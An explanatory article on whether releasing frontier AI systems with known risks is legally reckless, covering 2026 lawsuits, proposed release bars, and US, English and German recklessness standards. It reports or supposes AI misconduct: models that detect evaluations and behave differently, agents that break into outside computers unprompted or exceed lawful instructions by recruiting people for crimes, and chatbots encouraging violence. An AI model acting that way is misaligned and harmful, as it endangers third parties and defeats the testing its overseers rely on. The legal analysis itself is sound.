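# Recklessness and the release of AI systems with known risks: legal standards and proposals to bar further models

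## The proposals and the legal background

In law, recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, as in reckless driving. Some civil rules also cover a risk so obvious that anyone should have seen it. In 2026, lawyers, state officials and campaigners in the United States applied the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These critics argue that the companies release systems that they know are dangerous and cannot control. Some want to go beyond fines or damages and impose a release bar, an order or law that forbids a developer to release further models, either for a time or until it meets set conditions.

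Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer knows that its system can cause serious harm.
2. The developer cannot reliably control the system.
3. Releasing the system anyway takes an unjustifiable risk.
4. Taking that risk is recklessness.
5. The law should bar a reckless developer from further releases until it can show control.

### Who argues this way

In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued five AI developers in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups allege that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended, that no reliable method of controlling them exists, and that the companies "must be stopped". *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing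 new models as well as deploying them. The suit is therefore close to a proposal to bar further releases, but goes further.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June by James Uthmeier against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". In September, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). He argued premise 2, that OpenAI lacks the ability to regulate its own technology properly, according to the summary in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

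The developers grant part of this. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. A week earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. But a company can ask for limits on its whole industry without conceding that its own releases are unjustifiable. It may believe that its safeguards are adequate for the current model but will fail for a later one, or that holding back while others continue would achieve little, so Premise 3 still needs a separate argument.

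It is also possible to accept some of the premises without the others. Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, accepts that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. Porcaro proposes classing AI with "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, and does not discuss premise 4. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, wants AI executives to face damages and possibly prison if their products do harm, and doubts that the present US administration would regulate AI well. Baker's subtitle uses the term "criminal negligence", but the essay describes executives who know the danger and press on, which lawyers usually call recklessness.

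The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, agrees that the laboratories are knowingly doing something very dangerous, and concludes that the public should boycott them. A month later, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), Marcus came closer to premise 5 and called for these products to be withdrawn until they are fixed, like a car with defective brakes. Such a recall requires proof of the defect but not of the manufacturer's state of mind, so one can hold a version of premise 5 without taking a view on premise 4. Marcus also uses "reckless" more loosely than a court would. *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) describes generative AI itself as having become "more reckless", whereas the legal argument applies the term only to the developer.

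These writers also mean different things by "serious harm". The San Francisco complaint includes human extinction among the harms. Baker sets extinction aside and worries about a hacked traffic-control system, falsified drug trials and a bank's ruined records. Marcus does not worry much about extinction either. This matters for premise 1 because a developer can have good evidence that its system breaks into computers but only conjecture about whether a later system could end civilisation.

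### How developers build and release a model

A developer first trains a model on very large bodies of text, usually to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The next stage is post-training, which Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refinement for specific tasks. The developer also uses this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour as a set of rules. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can therefore arise unexpectedly and go undetected, which is why testing is so important.

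In a test, staff or outside experts give the model tasks in a closed environment and record how often it does something dangerous, or how easily they can get it to. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the results should determine whether and how a developer deploys the model, with options ranging from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release at all. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the current strategy as defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards so that one failure does less damage. One such safeguard is a filter, a program that checks requests or actions and blocks the bad ones.

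AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This affects what a developer can say it knows, because the failure rate in testing may be lower than the rate among customers.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Given a goal, it can search the web, write and run programs, log in to accounts, and choose its next step from what it finds. A run is one task from start to finish. OpenAI's guide, which the San Francisco complaint quotes, refers to systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it.

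Release means making a model available outside the company, which developers do in two ways. With hosted access, as with ChatGPT, the model stays on machines that the developer runs or rents, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which other programs send it requests). The developer can monitor use, tighten filters quickly or switch the model off. Developers can instead publish a model's weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Misuse of such open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Company practice varies, and Masnick (2026) observed that, as of July 2026, Anthropic had refused to release any open-weight model.

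The form of release affects both premise 2 and premise 5. A developer that hosts its model keeps at least the power to end the service after release, so a court that bars its next model could also order it to withdraw the current one. If the weights are downloadable, an order comes too late for any that the developer has already published.

### An invented example

The following case is an invention, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A developer has built an agent and tested it. With the developer's best filter switched on, 5 in every 10,000 runs still end with the agent breaking into outside computers, though nobody told it to. The developer expects 2 million runs a day after release. It therefore expects

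2,000,000 × 5/10,000 = 1,000

break-ins a day. It has these figures in hand and must decide whether to release.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a user tells a released model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer expected. Here, the known failure rate means the developer should expect break-ins. A single customer sees an agent that behaves properly in 99.95% of runs, but the developer can be practically certain that break-ins will happen every day, even without knowing which runs will cause them or whose computers will be affected.

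The example leaves open how much damage a typical break-in does and how much good the other runs do, and both bear on premise 3. It also treats 1,000 break-ins a day as a sound estimate, though a real estimate would have some error. If the developer had seen five break-ins in only 10,000 test runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 in 10,000, or about 300 to 2,300 break-ins a day.

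### The order of fault

Lawyers rank states of mind from most to least blameworthy: intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below them because it requires no fault. The US Supreme Court used examples involving cars to explain the upper part of this ranking in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about whether a crime that a person can commit recklessly counts as a "violent felony" under a federal sentencing law.

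A driver who steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, acts with intention, or "purpose" in American statutes. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going acts with knowledge, because he knows he will run the person over, even though he would prefer a clear road. Justice Elena Kagan gave both examples, according to Courthouse News, which also quotes a passage about a driver who injures a child. That driver acted recklessly because he was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of hitting someone and drove on anyway, though he was not practically certain that he would hit anyone.

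A driver who looks down to retune the radio, fails to notice a school crossing and hits a child there is negligent. She never saw the risk, but a reasonable driver would have been watching the road. Under strict liability, a haulier who takes explosives through a town must pay for the damage if a tyre bursts and the load explodes, even if he took every possible precaution.

*US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) summarizes Kagan's opinion as treating recklessness and negligence as less culpable than purpose and knowledge. It was published by the American Law Institute, the body of lawyers and judges that wrote the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. The developer in the example does not want the break-ins, so it does not act with purpose. It has measured their rate, so it cannot say that it failed to notice the risk, as a negligent developer could. Choosing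 between recklessness and knowledge is harder, because a break-in is very unlikely in any one run but practically certain over a day. Premise 4 claims only recklessness, but even that requires the risk to be unjustifiable, which a count of break-ins cannot establish by itself.

### Punishment, compensation and permission

Three branches of law can apply to a developer over the same release. They have different purposes, and different people can bring a case under each.

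Criminal law punishes offenders, and in the United States a public prosecutor brings the charge. A victim can report a crime but cannot normally prosecute it. The prosecutor must prove the conduct and the mens rea, the state of mind that the crime requires, which for some crimes is recklessness. A criminal investigation can proceed alongside a civil case. According to a press release from the Florida Attorney General, the state is suing OpenAI for damages and to stop the practices it complains of, while its Office of Statewide Prosecution conducts a separate criminal investigation. That investigation began after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University.

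Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation. In the invented example, the plaintiff could be any business whose computers the agent entered. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, so a plaintiff can often win by proving negligence. Recklessness matters mainly for additional awards such as punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish and deter. However, a plaintiff must trace the injury back to the developer, and the victim of a break-in may never learn that an AI system was involved. Plaintiffs also can't collect more than the company is able to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less when the potential disaster is largest.

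Courts in civil cases can also issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it. The plaintiff does not always have to be an injured person. A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public. Florida's has done so under a law against unfair trade practices and the older doctrine of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right common to everyone. The San Francisco plaintiffs are private groups that rely on a California statute.

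Regulation usually sets out in advance what companies may and may not do. A legislature makes the rules, and an agency inspects companies, grants or refuses licences, and penalises violations. Members of the public can complain to the agency but generally cannot make it act. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a supervisory authority for frontier AI and licences to deploy, and perhaps to develop, frontier models. Under such a scheme, an agency can refuse a release before anyone has been hurt and without proof of fault. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the case for using tort law but would still probably choose regulation if they could have only one. In Congress, several senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

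The five premises move from one branch of law to another. Recklessness is a term in criminal and tort law, where it helps determine what someone deserves or owes for a past act, whereas a release bar governs what a company may do next. The law can address both, as it does with drunk driving, Baker's comparison. A court punishes the driver for the offence, and the state suspends the licence the driver needs to drive again. Congress has created no such licence for AI models, so people who want premise 5 put into effect now are asking judges for injunctions.

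## Recklessness in criminal law

Premise 4 is hardest to prove in criminal law, because the prosecutor must establish every part of recklessness beyond reasonable doubt. Many American states take their definition from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person is reckless about a harm if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause it. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation, given why he acted and what he knew.

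### The Model Penal Code test

Conscious disregard means that the defendant was aware of the risk and went ahead. Without the awareness requirement, a driver who looks down to retune her radio would be as reckless as one who sees a school crossing and speeds through it. Recklessness would then be close to the Code's definition of negligence, which covers a person who "should be aware" of the risk. A developer that never tested its model is therefore at most negligent, unless the prosecutor can show that it was aware of the risk in some other way. Negligence under the Code also requires a gross deviation, so a lapse that makes someone liable for damages may still be too slight for a crime.

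The word "substantial" excludes trivial risks, such as the small risk of killing somebody that every driver knowingly takes. The Code gives no percentage, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the test, states that it is impossible to define precisely which risks count. Since the Code refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, a jury can weigh how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. A one-in-a-thousand risk may therefore be substantial if the harm would be many deaths, but not if it would be minor damage to a car.

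A risk can be substantial and still justifiable. The Hawaii commentary quotes the Code's drafter on a surgeon who performs a very dangerous operation for a proper purpose. If the patient has no safer chance of survival, the surgeon is not reckless, even if he expects the patient to die. Without the word "unjustifiable" in the definition, he would seem to be reckless, but he might still not be, because operating in those circumstances is not a gross deviation from good conduct. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Third Draft of Report 2* relied on this overlap between "unjustifiable" and "gross deviation" when it proposed a definition that required only awareness of a substantial risk and a gross deviation from reasonable care.

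Removing the requirement of a gross deviation would matter more. Suppose a developer tests a model for eight weeks, knowing that a careful rival would take ten and find a few more faults. A jury might think the developer should have waited. Without the requirement, that opinion would be enough to make the release criminal, provided the remaining risk was substantial. The requirement means the jury must find that the release fell far below the conduct of a law-abiding company.

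A prosecutor does not have to decide whether the developer in the invented example acted knowingly or only recklessly. Under the Code, proof of knowledge also satisfies a requirement of recklessness, and recklessness is enough if a statute names no state of mind. The definition of knowledge contains nothing about justification, so if every statistical certainty counted as knowledge, a firm that digs enough tunnels to be practically certain that a worker will die would have knowingly killed him. Prosecutors do not bring that charge. Recklessness fits these cases better because the jury has to consider why the firm took the risk.

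### Why the English courts returned to foresight

For about two decades, English judges used a definition of recklessness that did not always require awareness of the risk, and then they abandoned it. The earlier rule came from *R v Cunningham* (1957). A man had torn a gas meter from a cellar wall to steal the money inside, and the escaping gas seeped next door and partly asphyxiated a woman. The appeal court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that "maliciously" meant wickedly. The jury should have considered whether he foresaw that this kind of harm might happen and took the risk anyway.

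In *Caldwell* (decided in 1981, reported in 1982), the House of Lords considered the case of a drunk man who had set fire to a hotel after a quarrel with its owner. Lord Diplock held that a person who creates an obvious risk of damaging property is reckless if he recognises some risk and carries on, or if he gives the matter no thought. According to Crosby's *Recklessness* (2008), Lord Diplock considered the two states of mind equally blameworthy and doubted that a jury could reliably tell a defendant who had noticed a risk from one who had not thought about it.

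The new rule covered people who could not have done better. In *Elliott v C* (1983), an appeal court held that magistrates should have judged a girl with learning difficulties by the standard of an ordinary prudent adult. Yet the rule did not cover someone who considered whether there was a risk and wrongly decided there was none, because that person had neither recognised a risk nor failed to think about it.

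Shimmen, a martial artist, tried to use this gap in his defence. He had aimed a kick close to a shop window to show off his control, and broke the glass. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court disagreed. Crosby explains that the court took his evidence to mean that he had reduced the risk as far as he could, and so knew that some of it remained. Most developers with a safety team are in the same position. If a filter leaves 5 break-ins in 10,000 runs, the developer has reduced the risk but knows what is left. A developer that honestly concluded that its agent could not reach outside computers would have a real defence under a test of awareness, even if the conclusion was foolish.

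*R v G* (2003) ended the use of the *Caldwell* test. Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. According to Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a digest that includes the case, everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread. The judge still had to apply *Caldwell*, and the jury convicted them. The House of Lords allowed their appeal. Lord Bingham reasoned that conviction for a serious crime should depend on a culpable state of mind, and that stupidity or lack of imagination is not one. He also thought Lord Diplock had misread the statute, because Parliament had not meant to change what a prosecutor must prove when it replaced the old word "maliciously" with "reckless".

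The court could have kept *Caldwell* and compared children with other children of the same age. Lord Bingham objected that judges would then have to make similar allowances for people with mental disabilities, and would struggle to decide which other characteristics counted. Under the test that replaced *Caldwell*, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances he knows of, to take that risk. This is broader than the American definition in that it requires neither a substantial risk nor a gross lapse.

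Crosby argues that the courts went back too far. In her view, a man who never thinks about a danger because he does not care who gets hurt seems as blameworthy as one who notices it, so courts should consider why he gave it no thought. She suspects that they already do something like this. In *Booth v CPS* (2006), a pedestrian ran into the road and damaged a car, and the court upheld the finding that he must have closed his mind to the risk of damage. For AI developers, the dispute matters mainly for harms nobody tested for, because a company that has measured a failure rate and circulated the figure would struggle to argue that it was unaware of the risk.

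### Conditional intent and conscious negligence in Germany

German criminal law has no separate category of recklessness between intention and negligence. Someone who notices a risk and goes ahead anyway acts with either conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) or conscious negligence. He has conditional intent if he recognises that a harm is possible and accepts it for the sake of his goal, even if he would rather avoid it. He is consciously negligent if he recognises the same possibility but seriously trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that the harm will not happen.

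In a 1955 case, two men wanted to rob an acquaintance and planned to strangle him into unconsciousness with a leather belt. They realised that this might kill him, so they tried a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, they went back to the belt, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice treated the killing as intentional because they had used a method they knew might kill him, even though they had wanted to avoid killing him.

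In German law, the line between accepting a death and trusting that it won't happen can decide whether a killing is negligent, with a maximum of five years in prison, or murder, which carries life. After a street race in Berlin in 2016 killed another motorist, a trial court convicted both racers of murder. The Federal Court quashed the verdict in 2018, partly because the trial court had found that they formed the intent when it was already too late to avoid the crash. At a retrial the court convicted both of murder again, and in 2020 the Federal Court upheld that verdict for the driver whose car had struck the victim.

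An American prosecutor could call both groups reckless if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable and the conduct was bad enough. In Germany, the developer in the invented example could not seriously trust that no break-ins would occur, because it has calculated how many to expect. It might seriously trust that none of them would kill anyone, in which case it would be consciously negligent about deaths. A German prosecutor would also have to identify a person who held the required attitude, since companies there can receive regulatory fines but cannot be convicted of crimes.

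### Offences that need a death

Recklessness is not a crime in itself, because the statute must also specify some conduct or result. The Model Penal Code has several offences that could apply when someone endangers life:

| Offence | State of mind | Must someone die? |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-indifference murder | Recklessness that shows extreme indifference to the value of human life | Yes |
| Manslaughter | Recklessness | Yes |
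| Negligent homicide | Negligence | Yes |
| Reckless endangerment | Recklessness | No, danger of death or serious injury is enough |

Firing a gun into an occupied house is a standard example of extreme indifference. Most reckless killings are manslaughter, though states give the offence different names. *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and Design* (2007) surveys the statutes and finds that the most common formulation repeats the Code's language of consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. South Carolina requires "criminal negligence" for the offence but defines that term as reckless disregard of other people's safety.

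If nobody dies, a prosecutor generally cannot charge attempted manslaughter, because an attempt usually requires an intention to bring about the result. The prosecutor can instead charge reckless endangerment, a lesser offence that is a misdemeanour under the Code. This is the closest criminal law comes to punishing a dangerous release before the harm occurs.

*Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944) is the best-known American case about reckless management of a business. Barnett Welansky controlled the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub where a fire killed about 490 people in November 1942. The fire apparently began when a young employee lit a match to see while replacing a light bulb. Staff had kept some emergency exits locked or hidden, and crowds piled up at the others. Welansky had been in hospital for nearly two weeks when the fire broke out, but a jury convicted him of manslaughter, and the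 highest court of Massachusetts upheld the verdict.

In Commonwealth v. Welansky, the court held that a person who invites the public onto his premises has a duty to look after their safety, so failing to provide safe exits could be wanton or reckless conduct. The prosecutor did not have to prove that Welansky caused the fire, because fire from one source or another is a constant danger in such a place. It was enough that people died because he had disregarded their safety in the event of a fire. An AI developer may be comparable, since it may know that some prompt will set off a dangerous run even if it cannot predict which one.

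*Welansky* has limits as a precedent. The Massachusetts court said that a defendant too heedless to notice a grave danger could still be guilty if an ordinary person would have noticed it. That standard is closer to *Caldwell* than to the Model Penal Code, and a state that follows the Code would require proof that Welansky knew of the risk. The dangers of a locked exit were also familiar in 1942 and did not depend on contested forecasts.

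### How prosecutors convict a company

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and a company has no mind of its own, so its criminal liability depends on whose conduct and mental state the law attributes to it. US federal courts hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The Model Penal Code is narrower. For most serious offences, it holds a company liable only if the board or a senior manager authorised, carried out or recklessly tolerated the crime. Under that rule, a release decision by the chief executive is easier to attribute to the company than an engineer's decision to skip a test.

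In August 1978, a van struck a Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway. The car's fuel tank ruptured, and three teenage girls died in the fire. A grand jury charged Ford Motor Company with reckless homicide, which under state law required a "plain, conscious, and unjustifiable disregard" of the harm that might result. At trial, the prosecutor argued that Ford had known for years that the tank was vulnerable in rear collisions.

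But Ford had designed and sold the car before the relevant version of the law took effect on 1 July 1978. The state therefore had to prove that the company recklessly failed to warn owners or repair their cars in the 41 days before the crash. Ford replied that it had already announced a recall and was carrying it out as fast as it could. The judge excluded many internal documents about the design, and Ford presented evidence that the van had hit a nearly stationary car so fast that other small cars would have burned too. The trial showed that prosecutors could bring such a charge, but the jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

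One of these problems would be less serious for hosted AI models. A carmaker may have made its design decision years before a crash, and its later failure to act is an omission, for which the Code requires a legal duty. A developer that hosts a model acts anew each day by supplying it, with knowledge of whatever it has learnt since the launch. A charge over published weights would be more like the Pinto case, except that the developer could not recall them.

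In November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on an old transmission tower owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. The live line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. Under California law, the manslaughter counts required criminal negligence and the fire count required recklessness. The decisive evidence was that the hook had visibly worn down over decades and that inspections should have found the wear.

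The chief executive entered the pleas in person, but prosecutors charged no individual. The company faced a fine of about $3.5 million, a small sum for a firm of its size. A corporate conviction can therefore establish recklessness publicly without sending anyone to prison or stopping the business.

### When a user or an agent does the harm

For manslaughter, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant caused the death. Under the Model Penal Code, this means the death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The death must also fall within the risk he was aware of, or involve the same kind of harm and not be too remote or accidental.

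A prosecutor can lose a verdict if the defendant knew of one danger but a different one caused the death. In the Alaskan case *Johnson v. State*, the state accused a man of leaving a baby with a woman he knew was starving the child. The jury found that the baby had died from head trauma and that starvation had played no part, and the trial judge set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial. A developer could raise a similar argument if it knew that its model broke into computers but the model's advice about poisons caused the death.

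A user's own choice makes causation harder to prove. In *Regina v Kennedy*, a man supplied a drug to a friend, who took it and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction in 2007 because the friend was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a shooting and then carries it out also makes a free choice, and a more culpable one. American courts differ on where to draw the line. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of manslaughter after she told her suicidal boyfriend, by phone, to get back into a truck filling with fumes. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, reasoning that her pressure had overcome his will. That reasoning could matter where a chatbot pushes a vulnerable user towards suicide, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the company behind it was reckless.

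If an AI agent causes harm unprompted, no human choice comes between its release and the harm. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a "responsibility gap" in such cases. The agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind, and the user and the developer may be unable to predict what it will do. In one of his scenarios, an agent exceeds a lawful instruction and hires people online for physical tasks without telling them they are taking part in a crime. He proposes to close the gap partly by making developers liable for public harm and systemic risks without proof of fault.

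Accessory liability does not solve the problem. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that a person can be an accessory only to somebody else's crime. Software cannot commit a crime, so its owner cannot be its accessory. But the same fact helps a prosecutor prove causation. Courts treat a free human decision as a new cause because the person who made it is responsible for it, and that reason does not apply to an agent's output. A judge could regard the agent as a dangerous thing the developer set in motion, like a lorry with no brakes on a hill.

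Recklessness also narrows the responsibility gap, because a prosecutor does not have to show that the developer predicted a particular act. The developer in the invented example does not need to know which runs will go wrong, just as Welansky did not know who would light the match. The gap remains for kinds of behaviour that nobody had foreseen, and Krook's proposals would change the outcome in those cases.

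The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. For one of its offences, recklessness about the resulting damage is enough, but the access itself must still be intentional. A developer that expects break-ins but does not want them would therefore have a good defence to a hacking charge, even if releasing the system was reckless in the ordinary sense.

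### Criminal inquiries into AI developers

The most prominent criminal inquiry is Florida's investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured at least five. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced the investigation in April in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, allegedly asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI denied responsibility for the attack, Fortune (2026) reported.

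Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and its rules on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts and lists of employees who work on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for a decision and what they had considered, which matters for a charge against the company or an individual.

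Uthmeier relies on a theory of aiding and abetting. Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, the aider would have to be OpenAI or someone who works there. Florida's standard jury instruction requires the aider to have consciously intended the crime to take place, so recklessness would not be enough. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting.

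Manslaughter by "culpable negligence", which Florida courts define in terms close to recklessness, would fit the accusation better. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company consciously disregarded the danger, or should have recognised it, and that its conduct caused the deaths even though Ikner himself decided to shoot. *R v Jaswant Singh Chail* (2023), an English case that Krook discusses, gives them little help. A chatbot on the Replika app had encouraged Chail's plan to kill the Queen, and the judge found that its words were part of the reason he acted. But only Chail was on trial, and the judge did not examine Replika's liability.

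Florida has since widened its inquiry to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the main suspect had used ChatGPT, according to News From The States. On 29 September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described a probe into possible charges, and press coverage up to then had reported no indictment.

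That month Uthmeier also proposed a new criminal law. It would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime, including those with practical control over its design, training or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). CBS News reported that penalties could include suspending a company's activity in the state, and that legislators were unlikely to consider a bill before March 2027. His office had not published the full text, so it was unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. The proposal suggests that he doubts existing law reaches far enough.

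French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk and his platform X over its built-in chatbot, Grok. In May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office sought charges that include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, Newsday (2026) reported. Prosecutors had widened the investigation in January in response to the many sexualised images that Grok had produced at users' request. X "categorically denies any wrongdoing", according to Tech Policy Press. In France, prosecutors use a filing like the one made in May to ask an investigating judge to take over the inquiry, and the judge may later decide that there is no case to try. The Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry* (2026) calls the filing an "introductory indictment", which overstates its effect for an American reader. Complicity generally requires knowing assistance,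 so this case, like Florida's, does not directly test whether a release was reckless.

### Reckless endangerment in the invented example

Reckless endangerment requires a danger of death or serious bodily injury, which does not include stolen customer records or a crashed online shop. The 1,000 break-ins a day in the invented example therefore do not by themselves establish the offence.

Suppose, then, that 1 in every 10,000 break-ins disables something on which a life depends, such as a hospital's monitors or an ambulance dispatcher's computers. The developer should expect

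1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

such events a day, or one every ten days. Over a 30-day month it should expect three, and if they occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 95%.

The monthly figure is a better measure of the risk than the rate per run, because the Code refers to the risk from the defendant's conduct, and the developer's conduct is the single decision to release the system. At 2 million runs a day, the system would disable a life-critical system about three times a month. The defence would prefer to cite the rate per run, 1 in 20 million, which hardly sounds substantial. However, measuring the total risk means that carmakers would also meet the requirement of substantial risk, since almost any product that sells in the millions will endanger somebody. The jury would have to distinguish them from a reckless developer by asking whether the risk was justifiable and the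 deviation gross.

Awareness would also be hard to prove, because the developer measured break-ins, not their effects on hospitals. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone senior had recognised the danger to life, such as a memo that mentions hospitals or a report of an earlier incident. Jurors may infer awareness from how obvious a danger is, but they do not have to. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes Florida's September filing against OpenAI, which alleges that the company's systems hacked outside servers, sometimes without its knowledge. If so, the first intrusions may be little evidence of conscious disregard, but a company that learns of them and continues unchanged has a much weaker defence.

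That evidence would establish that the hypothetical developer was aware of a substantial risk. The developer could still be acquitted if the risk was justified, for example if it showed that the agent prevents more deaths than it risks causing and that no available filter would have done better. If the developer had a better filter and left it out to meet a launch date, a jury could reasonably convict.

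The offences available to a prosecutor also vary by state. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general offence of reckless endangerment. New York has one, which requires conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury, and Florida punishes exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence. The usual penalty for a company would be a fine, so a conviction would not automatically stop it from releasing another model. But a court can attach conditions to a company's probation. While PG&E was on federal probation over a gas pipeline explosion, the judge ordered it to comply with the rules on clearing trees around its power lines.

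## Recklessness in tort law

A plaintiff seeking damages usually has an easier task than a prosecutor. The plaintiff must show only that most of the facts are more likely than not, and in many states the civil definition of recklessness also covers defendants who missed a risk that should have been obvious to them. That definition comes from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law, which do not bind courts but which judges often adopt.

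### The two Restatement definitions

Under section 500 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a person is reckless if they act, or fail in a duty to act, "knowing or having reason to know" of facts that would lead a reasonable person to realise that the conduct creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm, substantially greater than the risk needed for negligence. Justia's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* quotes the section in notes to a California jury instruction. The notes also cite a 2016 ruling that a jury may see knowingly breaking staffing rules to cut costs, at the expense of elderly patients' safety, as different in kind from simple negligence.

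Suppose a driver knows that her brakes have failed twice this week. If she sets off down a steep street, she is reckless under section 500 even if she never thinks of the danger, because a reasonable person with her knowledge would recognize it. "Having reason to know" also covers a driver who does not know that her brakes are faulty but has noticed fluid under the car and a grinding noise, from which a reasonable person would infer the fault.

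Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the volume on physical and emotional harm, sets two requirements for recklessness. First, the person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone else in the same situation. Second, the burden of taking the omitted precaution must have been so slight, compared with the size of the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference to the risk.

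The newer test, in section 2, is stricter about knowledge because the defendant must actually know the facts that make the risk obvious. It also has the jury compare the risk with the burden of reducing it, whereas section 500 has the jury ask how far the risk exceeded ordinary negligence. Taking a fairly modest risk can therefore be reckless under section 2 if the burden of reducing it was very small.

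Suppose the developer in the invented example has a second filter that would cut break-ins from 1,000 a day to 100 and slow each run by a tenth of a second. A developer that released the agent without it would seem indifferent. But if no such filter exists, the only effective precaution may be to withhold the agent, and the burden of doing so includes losing all the good the agent would have done. Critics who argue that developers have no reliable means of control (premise 2) therefore undercut the claim that the developer left out an easy precaution. They have to show that the risk is large enough to make even cancelling the release a slight burden by comparison.

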